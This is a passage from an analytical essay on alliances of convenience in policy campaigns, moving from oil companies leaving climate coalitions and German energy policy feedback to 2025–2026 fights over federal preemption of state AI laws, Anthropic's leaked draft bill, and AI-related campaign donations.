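Before leaving, Shell talked to Exxon, its partner in many joint ventures, and concluded that the exit would not harm their relationship. If Exxon had threatened those ventures, leaving would have been worth much less.

The next companies to leave agreed with the coalition about the treaty, but that was not enough to keep them. Ford and DaimlerChrysler said that leaving did not mean they supported binding limits, and Texaco repeated its opposition to Kyoto when it quit, according to the environmental news site edie. Down To Earth's *A business group critical of the Kyoto Treaty loses yet another member* quotes Texaco's spokesperson as saying the company wanted to speak for itself and through broader organisations.

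Shareholder resolutions and a campaign by the group Ozone Action had made membership in the coalition embarrassing. Members also had less need for the coalition after July 1997, when the Senate voted 95 to 0 against any climate treaty that exempted developing countries or would seriously harm the American economy. The coalition tried to raise money for another campaign after Kyoto, but one official recalled that "the appetite just wasn't there for it." Most members thought the Senate would block the treaty anyway.

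In March 2000 the coalition reorganised itself to admit only trade associations. It faded after President George W. Bush withdrew from the Kyoto Protocol in 2001, and it announced in January 2002 that it had disbanded. Under the staying condition, success damaged the coalition as failure would have, because an alliance that has already won has little left to offer its members.

### The US Climate Action Partnership

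BP and ConocoPhillips later joined an alliance with the opposite aim, the US Climate Action Partnership. It brought utilities, manufacturers and oil companies together with environmental groups, including the Natural Resources Defense Council and the Environmental Defense Fund. The partnership worked by consensus, and its blueprint became a foundation for the cap-and-trade bill that the House of Representatives narrowly passed in June 2009. On February 16, 2010, BP America, ConocoPhillips and the equipment maker Caterpillar announced they would not renew their memberships.

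ConocoPhillips (2010) complained that the proposals in Congress disadvantaged the transport sector, penalised American refineries compared with foreign ones, and ignored how natural gas could help cut emissions. BP's spokesman blamed concessions to the coal industry, which he said would leave demand for gas flat or falling for 10 to 15 years, according to AFP's *Companies leave US climate coalition* (2010). Caterpillar, like the other two, said the proposed laws treated it unfairly. *Oil majors go solo with emissions campaign* reported that BP also linked its departure to the debate's turn towards specific details.

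None of the companies renounced the alliance's main goal, and ConocoPhillips restated its "strong commitment" to mandatory federal cuts. Its complaints were about how a law would divide the cost among industries, a secondary aspect in the framework's terms. Allies bound by conviction would be expected to concede such points to keep the coalition together. BP and ConocoPhillips instead put these points ahead of the coalition, which is fairly good evidence that for them this was an alliance of convenience. For a refiner, most of the money at stake depended on how the costs were divided. But a company can sincerely want a carbon limit and still object to paying for other industries' exemptions.

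The companies had tried to change the terms from inside. Inside Climate News' *Oil Giants BP, ConocoPhillips Drop Out of US Climate Action Partnership* (2010) describes a plan that the oil companies circulated within the group and that became public in November 2009. The plan would have shifted more of the cost of transport emissions from refiners to drivers, through a fuel fee linked to the price of carbon. The group apparently never accepted it, so by early 2010 membership no longer gave the oil companies much influence over the clauses that mattered most to them.

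The timing suggests that the bill's fading prospects mattered too, although none of the companies cited them. The House bill they objected to was already eight months old. More recently, the Copenhagen climate conference had failed to produce a binding deal in December, and the Democrats had lost a Senate seat to a critic of the bill in January. Public concern had also fallen. *High Hopes and Bitter Disappointment* (Guber and Bosso, 2012) reports that 28% of Americans worried "a great deal" about global warming in March 2010, down 13 percentage points from three years before. Myron Ebell, who campaigned against the bill, took the exits as a sign that the companies thought it was dead. However, the companies left by not renewing their memberships, so they may have left then simply because renewal was due.

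Critics doubted that the companies had ever been committed. Shelley Alpern of Trillium Asset Management had helped press ConocoPhillips on climate before it joined the partnership in 2007. Asked whether the company had since met her firm's expectations, she replied, "No, quite the opposite." BP, ConocoPhillips and Shell also belonged to the American Petroleum Institute, which was organising rallies against the bill.

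Shell, however, was the only oil company remaining in the partnership, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *BP, ConocoPhillips drop out of Climate Action Program* (2010). It too refined oil and sold gas, so having those interests did not force an oil company to leave. Ford and Chrysler also stayed, although ten years earlier they had refused to endorse binding limits. Shell may have stayed because it believed more strongly in climate policy, or because it had a different mix of businesses.

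Shell's later record doesn't settle the matter. In 2019 it announced that it would leave an American refiners' lobby because the two disagreed on climate policy (Bousso, 2019, *Shell to quit U.S. refining lobby over climate disagreement*). But it had earlier left a pro-climate business group that it helped to found, while it was under pressure to stop drilling in the Arctic (Cuff, *Shell leaves Corporate Leaders Group on Climate Change*). Judging the company by either exit alone would probably be misleading.

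The 2010 departures were probably more a result of the bill's decline than a cause of it. Guber and Bosso blame the bill's failure mainly on the recession, the fight over health care and the widening gap between the parties. By some estimates, environmental groups and their allies spent nearly $100 million on the campaign, and an Obama administration official complained that the campaign had not won over a single Republican.

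### Laws that create their own supporters

An alliance based on interest can last much longer if a law gives its members benefits to defend. Political scientists call this policy feedback, meaning that a policy changes the politics that produced it. A law can move resources so that some companies grow and others shrink, and its results can change what people think of it.

In *Explaining Advocacy Coalition Change with Policy Feedback*, Schmid, Sewerin and Schmidt (2019) traced both effects in German energy policy. They collected 3,387 newspaper articles from three parliamentary terms between 1983 and 2013 and coded 3,900 statements in which 288 organisations and politicians supported coal, nuclear power or renewables. They then read the records of 30 parliamentary debates to find out why the parties had changed their positions.

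In the 1980s most of these actors backed coal, nuclear power or both, and the renewables camp was small. By 2009–13 it was the largest of the three camps. Germany began subsidising solar research in the early 1980s and passed a law in 2000 that guaranteed fixed prices for renewable electricity. Renewable capacity rose from about 7 gigawatts in 2000 to 85 in 2015, and new power companies, trade associations and research institutes joined the debate in support of the policy that had helped them grow. Nuclear capacity fell by about half over the same period. The nuclear camp lost one of its main members in 2011, when Siemens, which had built all 17 of the country's nuclear plants, gave up its reactor business.

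Established parties also changed their position. The Christian Democrats had argued that renewables could never replace another energy source on a large scale, citing a failed government-funded wind turbine project. By the third period they were pointing to falling costs and new jobs. According to Schmid and colleagues, this shift began before the Fukushima nuclear accident of 2011. An interest created by a law can therefore change beliefs later, even among people who never received a subsidy.

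The study recorded who praised which technology, but not whether they worked together. The three camps also overlapped a good deal. Their highest score in any period was 0.244 on a measure of how sharply a network divides into groups, and researchers usually look for at least 0.4. Schmid and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot say how much of the change was due to policy rather than to accidents, public opinion or party politics.

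Public money is not enough to keep a coalition strong either. Germany spent up to €327 billion protecting its coal industry between 1983 and 2014, but the coalition supporting coal still shrank. The subsidies softened the decline as the government gradually closed the mines, but they gave no one a reason to invest in coal's future.

An investment that depends on a law raises *F* in the staying condition. Suppose the energy company in the earlier example builds equipment that will earn it $60 million if the law survives and nothing if it doesn't. Suppose also that its membership could decide whether the law survives. Even if the odds of success fall to 20%, staying is worth $10 million, twice as much as leaving. The company therefore has a reason to stay in the alliance in bad years, whatever it thinks about the climate.

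DuPont went through a change of this kind over the ozone layer. It was the largest producer of CFCs, the chemicals that deplete ozone, and it fought limits on them for years. In 1986 it supported an international agreement, and in 1988, the year after governments signed the Montreal Protocol, it said it would stop making CFCs. The evidence against CFCs had become much stronger, and that may have persuaded the company. DuPont was also well placed to sell substitutes, which cost more than CFCs and which few customers would have bought without a treaty. Once it had invested in them, a weaker treaty would have hurt it. Other companies reacted differently to Montreal, and Brulle reports that industry designed the Global Climate Coalition partly to avoid a similar mandate on carbon.

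California's electric car rule also created supporters, but they were not powerful enough. Collantes counted one organisation from the electric-drive industry at the 1990 hearing and 13 at the 2003 hearing. The cluster that most opposed the existing programme included most of the regulator's board members, along with Ford, Honda and Toyota, but none of the 13 electric-drive organisations.

Frontier AI bills are less likely than energy subsidies to build a constituency like Germany's, because a developer would lose little of its compliance spending if the law disappeared. Auditors and evaluators are the exception. If Illinois's annual audits create a profession that depends on them for income, its members will have a strong reason to defend the requirement, even if they joined only for the fees.

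### How long an alliance needs to last

An alliance that breaks up quickly may still have succeeded, since a law stays in force after its supporters part. In California, environmental advocates and businesses campaigned together for tougher sales targets for zero-emission trucks and got them despite the trucking industry's objections, according to Legal Planet's *The Story of California’s Advanced Clean Trucks Regulation* (2026). They had to stay together only until the regulator decided. The same decision also gave the truckers a system of tradable credits that made it easier to comply.

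Companies that accept a rule when it is adopted may still oppose it later. Carmakers put up little resistance to California's electric car rule in 1990 because it was a small part of a much larger programme with earlier deadlines, and reviews every two years gave them further chances to fight it. General Motors had also announced that it would build an electric car, which made it awkward for its competitors to call the idea impossible. But by 1996, before the rule had been enforced as written, General Motors was in the cluster of opponents, and by 2003 it and Chrysler were challenging parts of the programme in court.

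Developers that endorse frontier bills could follow the same path. Anthropic and OpenAI both supported Illinois's SB 315, but its main new duty, the audits, starts about a year and a half after the governor signed it. That leaves the companies time to ask legislators for changes before the audits cost them anything.

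## Federal preemption and campaign money as tests of AI alliances

A federal law that overrides state AI laws would help developers but could hurt the safety groups that have campaigned beside them. Developers would save money by following one set of rules instead of several, even if those rules were as strict as the strictest state's. Safety groups would lose the laws they have already won in California, New York and Illinois.

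In principle, safety groups could accept federal preemption if the national law offered at least as much protection as they expect from state laws, including stricter ones that states may pass later. Suppose a group scores the protection from current state laws at 40 points and sees an even chance that states will add 60 within a few years (all figures are invented). Without a federal law, it expects 40 + 0.5 × 60 = 70 points, so it should reject a national law worth 60, even though that law is stronger than the current state laws. A group that put the chance of stricter state laws at 10% would expect only 46 points and should accept the national law. The two groups could therefore disagree about preemption even if they agreed entirely about the danger from AI.

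### Attempts to block state laws since 2025

In 2025 Republicans in Congress proposed to stop states from regulating AI for ten years, without putting federal rules in their place. CryptoSlate's *Anthropic CEO calls for AI transparency* describes the aim as avoiding a patchwork of local rules. The Financial Times reported that lobbyists for Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta were urging senators to adopt the ban. Anthropic's Dario Amodei opposed it in a newspaper article, arguing that AI would change far too much in ten years. In July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop the proposal.

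Amodei's critics also had a reasonable argument. Reason quoted Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, who thought Amodei had understated the burden of state regulation. In Chilson's view, the real choice was between a federal transparency rule and state laws with audits, liability and criminal penalties.

Supporters of a ban on state AI laws then tried to attach one to the annual defence bill. LawAI, a legal research group, correctly expected this to fail and noted that an ordinary bill would need seven Democratic votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster. President Trump instead signed an executive order to curb state AI laws, but both Republican and Democratic states kept legislating, according to the newsletter article *AI* (Parekh, 2026).

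The Carnegie Endowment (2025), a think tank, found that Congress does not usually override state law without a federal replacement. Congress is most likely to act when companies fear a growing number of state rules more than any single national rule, and when supporters of regulation are willing to compromise.

A ban on state AI laws with no federal replacement was easy for the whole industry to support, because it removed rules without adding any. A federal replacement divides companies because its terms affect them differently. Most of a venture investor's start-ups are too small for frontier bills to cover, so they gain little from a national law that overrides only those bills. They care more about state laws on chatbots or automated hiring. A large developer gains more from uniform frontier rules but has to pay for any audits they require.

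By the summer of 2026, the largest AI developers were backing different designs for regulation. Google wanted an industry-based regulator under federal supervision, OpenAI was trying to get states to copy one another's laws, and Anthropic was asking for mandatory testing. They all still preferred national rules to fifty sets of state rules. This pattern is roughly what one would expect of an alliance of convenience once its members have to choose a replacement for state rules, but companies with the same policy core beliefs could also disagree about design.

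### The Trahan and Obernolte bill

On June 4, 2026, Representatives Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, offered a replacement. Their draft, the Great American AI Act, would have frozen state laws on AI development for three years. In exchange, OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind would have faced audits twice a year, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026).

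Unions, consumer advocates and House Democrats objected within hours of the draft's release. A safety group complained that the plan did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, Roll Call reported in *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The next day, Trahan answered critics in her own party on WBUR radio, in *Rep. Lori Trahan is working across the aisle on AI regulation* (2026). The opponents were themselves something of an alliance of convenience, since a union that wants to keep state protections for workers and a group that fears a catastrophe could both oppose the bill without sharing a view of AI.

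Another critic, Weinberg, thought even a three-year freeze was too long. He argued in *A "patchwork" of AI laws is a feature, not a bug* that many states working at once would find problems a single regulator would miss. He wanted Congress to set a minimum standard for the most serious risks and let states go further.

On June 10 Anthropic told Congress not to block state laws unless lawmakers passed a "rigorous" federal law on catastrophic risks, Sunil (2026) reported in *Anthropic urges US to not block state AI regulations*. The company was therefore not opposed to all federal preemption.

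On July 23, Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act, a bill based on the draft, with Trahan among its five original cosponsors. The bill sets duties by developer size and includes independent audits and incident reporting, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) found in mid-September that none of the 11 had reached the House floor.

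### The bill that Anthropic circulated

On October 16, 2026, Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. Under the draft, outside evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and periodically assess developers and their models. Developers could pay the evaluators as long as the fee didn't depend on the findings, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). An evaluator that found an imminent risk would have to tell the department within 72 hours of finishing its assessment.

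Under Anthropic's draft bill, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of doing more than $1 billion in damage. The risk also had to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control, Reuters reported in *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety bill to lawmakers, Politico reports* (2026). California's SB 53 uses the same figures for deaths and damage to define the risks that a developer must plan for. Using them to decide when the government can intervene, as Anthropic's draft did, is much more demanding.

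Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that the draft would have required the Commerce Department to make its case to a federal court and barred any other agency or official from suspending a model. The court would have decided every question without deferring to the department or the evaluator. Hashim (2026) wrote in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that the court would also have had to consider how blocking the model would harm the developer, its users and the public.

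The draft federal law would have preempted state laws on public disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting, including SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315, all of which Anthropic had supported. On a plain reading, it would also have preempted the outside evaluations that Anthropic was then backing in Massachusetts. It would not have preempted state laws on child safety and civil rights.

The FRONTIER Act would override much the same state frontier laws as Anthropic's draft, so the safety groups that supported it had already accepted some preemption. They objected to what Anthropic offered in return. FRONTIER would set standards and licensing requirements for evaluators, whereas Anthropic's draft would let evaluators certify themselves. The draft would also make it much harder to block a model and prevent state legislatures and courts from suspending one because of a catastrophic risk.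 But Hashim thought some of its provisions were better than FRONTIER's, including those on company security, models that escape containment and automated AI research.

The draft was also weaker than Anthropic's June proposal. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei had compared frontier models to airliners and called for a testing regime like the Federal Aviation Administration's. Amodei (2026), *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on November 30, went further than both the draft and the June proposal.

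| | Anthropic in June | Draft bill in October | Amodei in November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who tests models | A government agency, or private bodies that government authorises and inspects | Private evaluators that register but need no licence | Government agencies, or private bodies they license |
| Who can block a model | Government, in light of outside testing | A federal court, at the Commerce Department's request | Government, through a defined administrative process |
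| What they can block | Release and continued use | Release and use | Release and internal training runs |
| State frontier laws | Congress should override them only with a rigorous federal law | Federal law overrides many of them | Federal law should mainly set a minimum |

### The objections and Anthropic's answer

Most of the named critics were lawyers or policy specialists who objected to particular clauses. Charlie Bullock of LawAI said that without licensing, evaluators would compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point". Nathan Calvin, general counsel of Encode, said the draft made him "viscerally angry". He pointed out that it directed courts to weigh the harm from blocking a model but not the harm from failing to block it. He thought it would probably make an order against a dangerous model harder to get than under existing law.

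The draft also did not let the Commerce Department set standards for evaluators or for what counts as a safe model. Nat Purser of AVERI, a group that works on AI auditing, argued that a law that overrides many state safety laws should at least create federal rules that can change over time. Otherwise, only Congress could strengthen the federal rules.

Within days, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, conceded that the wording on preemption was "not precise enough" and promised to revise it. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes his statement at length. Cimino said the company wanted states to keep an important role in setting standards for evaluators and in regulating whether a developer can shut down its models. He also said it was probably time to reconsider the thresholds for deaths and damage.

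Cimino defended the rest of the approach. Some members of Congress won't support an AI law unless it restrains the states, he said, so anyone who wants a federal law has to deal with preemption. He thought courts should apply a meaningful standard before the government halts a model, to guard against abuse, but agreed the bar should not be so high that nobody ever uses the power.

Mowshowitz, a writer on AI, was not persuaded. He thought the government should be able to take a model down first and argue afterwards, since some mistakes with frontier AI cannot be undone. An evaluator the developer had chosen might also be the government's only source of information about what was happening inside the company.

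By early December Anthropic had changed its stated position but had not published a revised bill. Parekh reports that Amodei's November essay said federal law should be primarily a floor and not a ceiling. On December 7, Amodei replied to a critic in a post that 凤凰网 translated in full in *一边训练Claude，一边给AI“踩刹车”* (2026). He wrote that the preemption language had been too broad and that it had been a mistake to make the text look like a complete bill. He said he hadn't read it himself because it was never a serious attempt to get a law passed, and that congressional offices had asked for Anthropic's ideas in legislative form. He wasn't sure Anthropic would write another bill, and said it might offer lawmakers a looser framework instead.

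### A payoff, or a disagreement about means

Hashim took the draft as a sign that Anthropic's business interests had outweighed its concern for safety. This is plausible because the administration had used export controls in June to force Anthropic to withdraw its Fable model, which gave the company more reason than most to want a court to check the government's power over it. Mowshowitz thought Anthropic was more worried about enforcement against itself than about the government being unable to enforce rules against everyone.

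Cimino's statement complicates this explanation, because he said the power to block models would not replace the government's national security authorities or export controls. If so, the draft would not have prevented a repeat of what happened in June. But his account is hard to reconcile with the reported clause barring other agencies from suspending a model, so how much protection Anthropic would have gained depends on how courts read the two together.

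The timing gives the commercial account some support. Anthropic circulated its draft when Congress already had a stricter bill and states were considering stricter laws. A company that wanted to hedge would have offered a mild bill then. But FRONTIER had stalled in the House, and someone who doubted it could pass might also have offered a milder version to get something enacted. Amodei's account of earlier bills fits that explanation. He wrote that in 2024 he concluded SB 1047 would almost certainly fail unless at least one large AI company was neutral towards it, and that he spent weeks trying to soften the industry's opposition.

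The clauses are mixed evidence of commercial motives. The bill's purpose does not easily explain why it requires weighing the harm to developers but not the harm from leaving a model in use. But the duties on security and automated research would have added to Anthropic's burdens. EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text* reports that some social media users suspected the company's broader strategy would disadvantage open-source competitors. The draft itself is a poor example of such a strategy, since its critics complained mainly that it asked too little of developers.

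Anthropic and its critics may also have agreed on the danger and been arguing about means. A month before the leak, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies must slow how fast they improve AI. Calvin, Bullock and Purser likewise wanted the government to be able to stop a dangerous model. Whether the government should go through a court first is a secondary aspect in the framework's terms.

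Amodei's December post defended the court procedure on safety grounds. He argued that an agency that can block releases at will may never develop a disciplined process, and so may approve too much, while one that has to justify its decisions to a court will often be more rigorous. This is a reasonable argument for judicial review, but it doesn't justify every clause, since a court could review the government's decisions just as well if evaluators needed a licence. Amodei acknowledged that Anthropic has biases, but asked safety advocates not to automatically dismiss its views as corporate interest.

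The AI Futures Project, a research group, welcomed the November essay as a step in the right direction, but Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, listed serious disagreements. Amodei thinks the right choices can make the risks very small and that stopping AI development is neither feasible nor desirable. Lifland's group thinks making superintelligent AI safe will take many years, so it wants to pause research as soon as possible and seek an international agreement. They disagree about how hard the problem is and how far governments must go to solve it, which are policy core questions that better drafting would not settle.

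The leak strained Anthropic's relations with safety groups, but the public record doesn't show that it ended their joint work. Encode and Anthropic had supported the same Massachusetts provision, which legislators were still negotiating in December, and the federal quarrel gave neither a reason to drop it.

On balance, the draft's terms for blocking a model somewhat favour the commercial account. The preemption clause is weaker evidence, because many of Anthropic's critics preferred a bill that also overrode state frontier laws. Anthropic's retreat fits both accounts, since a company would correct a draft that fell short of strong rules whether it believed in those rules or was worried about its reputation.

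Cimino promised the revision before the November elections, so Anthropic did not simply wait to see who won. Amodei set out the stronger version after the elections, when Democrats were about to take control of both houses of Congress and a law blocking the states had become less likely. But he had also opposed a bare ban on state laws in 2025, when Republicans controlled Congress and the White House. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) describes a "chilly reception" for his new proposals outside the company. Supporting a bill that contained them would commit Anthropic to much more than an essay does.

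### Who paid for the campaigns

Donations cost more than letters of support, so they are better evidence that a donor cares about a policy, but they don't show why the donor cares. A company can spend $20 million on a law because it thinks the law is right or because it expects to gain more than $20 million from it.

Leading the Future, a group of political committees that opposes heavy state regulation of AI, began in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments. Its main backers included Andreessen Horowitz and Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI. The group said a patchwork of state laws would slow American innovation and help China. Its first target was Alex Bores, who had sponsored the RAISE Act in the New York legislature and was running for Congress.

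Anthropic funded some of the opposition. In February 2026 it announced a $20 million gift to Public First Action, a group led by two former members of Congress, Democrat Brad Carson and Republican Chris Stewart. Carson also heads Americans for Responsible Innovation. The group wanted transparency rules for developers and limits on chip exports, and it opposed overriding state laws unless Congress passed stronger protections. Some of its first advertisements supported two Republicans, Marsha Blackburn, who had helped defeat the 2025 ban on state regulation, and Pete Ricketts, who favoured chip controls.

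Meta set up its own committees instead of relying on Leading the Future. One focused on California and another, the American Technology Excellence Project, on other states. By early 2026 Meta had reportedly set aside about $65 million for them.

| Donor | Recipient | Announced or reported sum | Main aim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Andreessen Horowitz, Greg Brockman and others | Leading the Future | Over $100 million | National rules in place of state laws |
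| Meta | Its own committees | About $65 million | State politicians who favour AI development |
| Anthropic | Public First Action | $20 million | Safety rules, and no preemption without stronger ones |

These are early commitments, so they probably understate what each side had spent by November. It would also be hard to infer much about motives from a list of winning candidates, because committees often back candidates who are likely to win anyway.

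Andreessen Horowitz's and Meta's political spending matches their commercial interests fairly closely. Andreessen Horowitz has stakes in many young companies and gains if they face fewer state rules. Meta has products in every state, and states have been regulating chatbots as well as frontier models, so spending on state races makes commercial sense for Meta. But both companies have also long argued that heavy regulation slows useful technology, and their donations fit that belief equally well. Meta's decision to run separate committees suggests that the industry's alliance is looser than its shared opposition to state laws implies.

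Brockman's donations are harder to interpret because they came from him and not from OpenAI. In December 2025 OpenAI expressed support for the RAISE Act, while a group funded by Brockman, its president, was trying to keep the act's sponsor out of Congress. A year later, Brockman and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called for shared limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people. Parekh notes that their essay gives government no role in enforcing those limits. Brockman could sincerely think that AI is dangerous and that companies should manage the danger themselves, which would make the essay consistent with his donations. Leaving the danger to companies would also keep OpenAI free of binding rules.

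Anthropic's gift is somewhat better evidence of belief, because it funded a campaign to put duties on developers like Anthropic. In his December post, Amodei describes funding opposition to Leading the Future as part of a largely defensive effort to stop the worst federal preemption bills. Still, as with SB 53 and the chip bills, some of the policies the gift supported would burden Anthropic little or even help it against Chinese rivals.

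The gift also makes the October draft harder to explain. Anthropic was funding a group that opposed preemption without stronger protections, and then its lobbyists circulated a text that critics described as almost exactly that. A firm that wanted weak federal rules above all would have had little reason to fund the group. Haste and poor oversight, which is roughly Amodei's explanation, would account for the contradiction. Another possible explanation is that Anthropic opposed preemption on other people's terms but was willing to accept it on its own.

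Anthropic's employees also donated more than $64,000 to Massachusetts candidates and political committees as legislators weighed the new safety rules, according to *Anthropic Employees Donate Over $64,000 To Massachusetts State Campaigns* (Beale, 2026). That is about 0.3% of the company's gift to Public First Action. Employees who give their own money may be acting on conviction, but those who own shares in Anthropic also gain if its strategy works.

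Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026, and Senate Democrats are preparing a broad AI bill for the new session, though President Trump would still have to sign it. Leading the Future's donors are now less likely to get a national law that preempts state AI laws and places few requirements on developers. If they keep giving, their donations will be better evidence of belief than those they made in 2025, when such a law seemed achievable.
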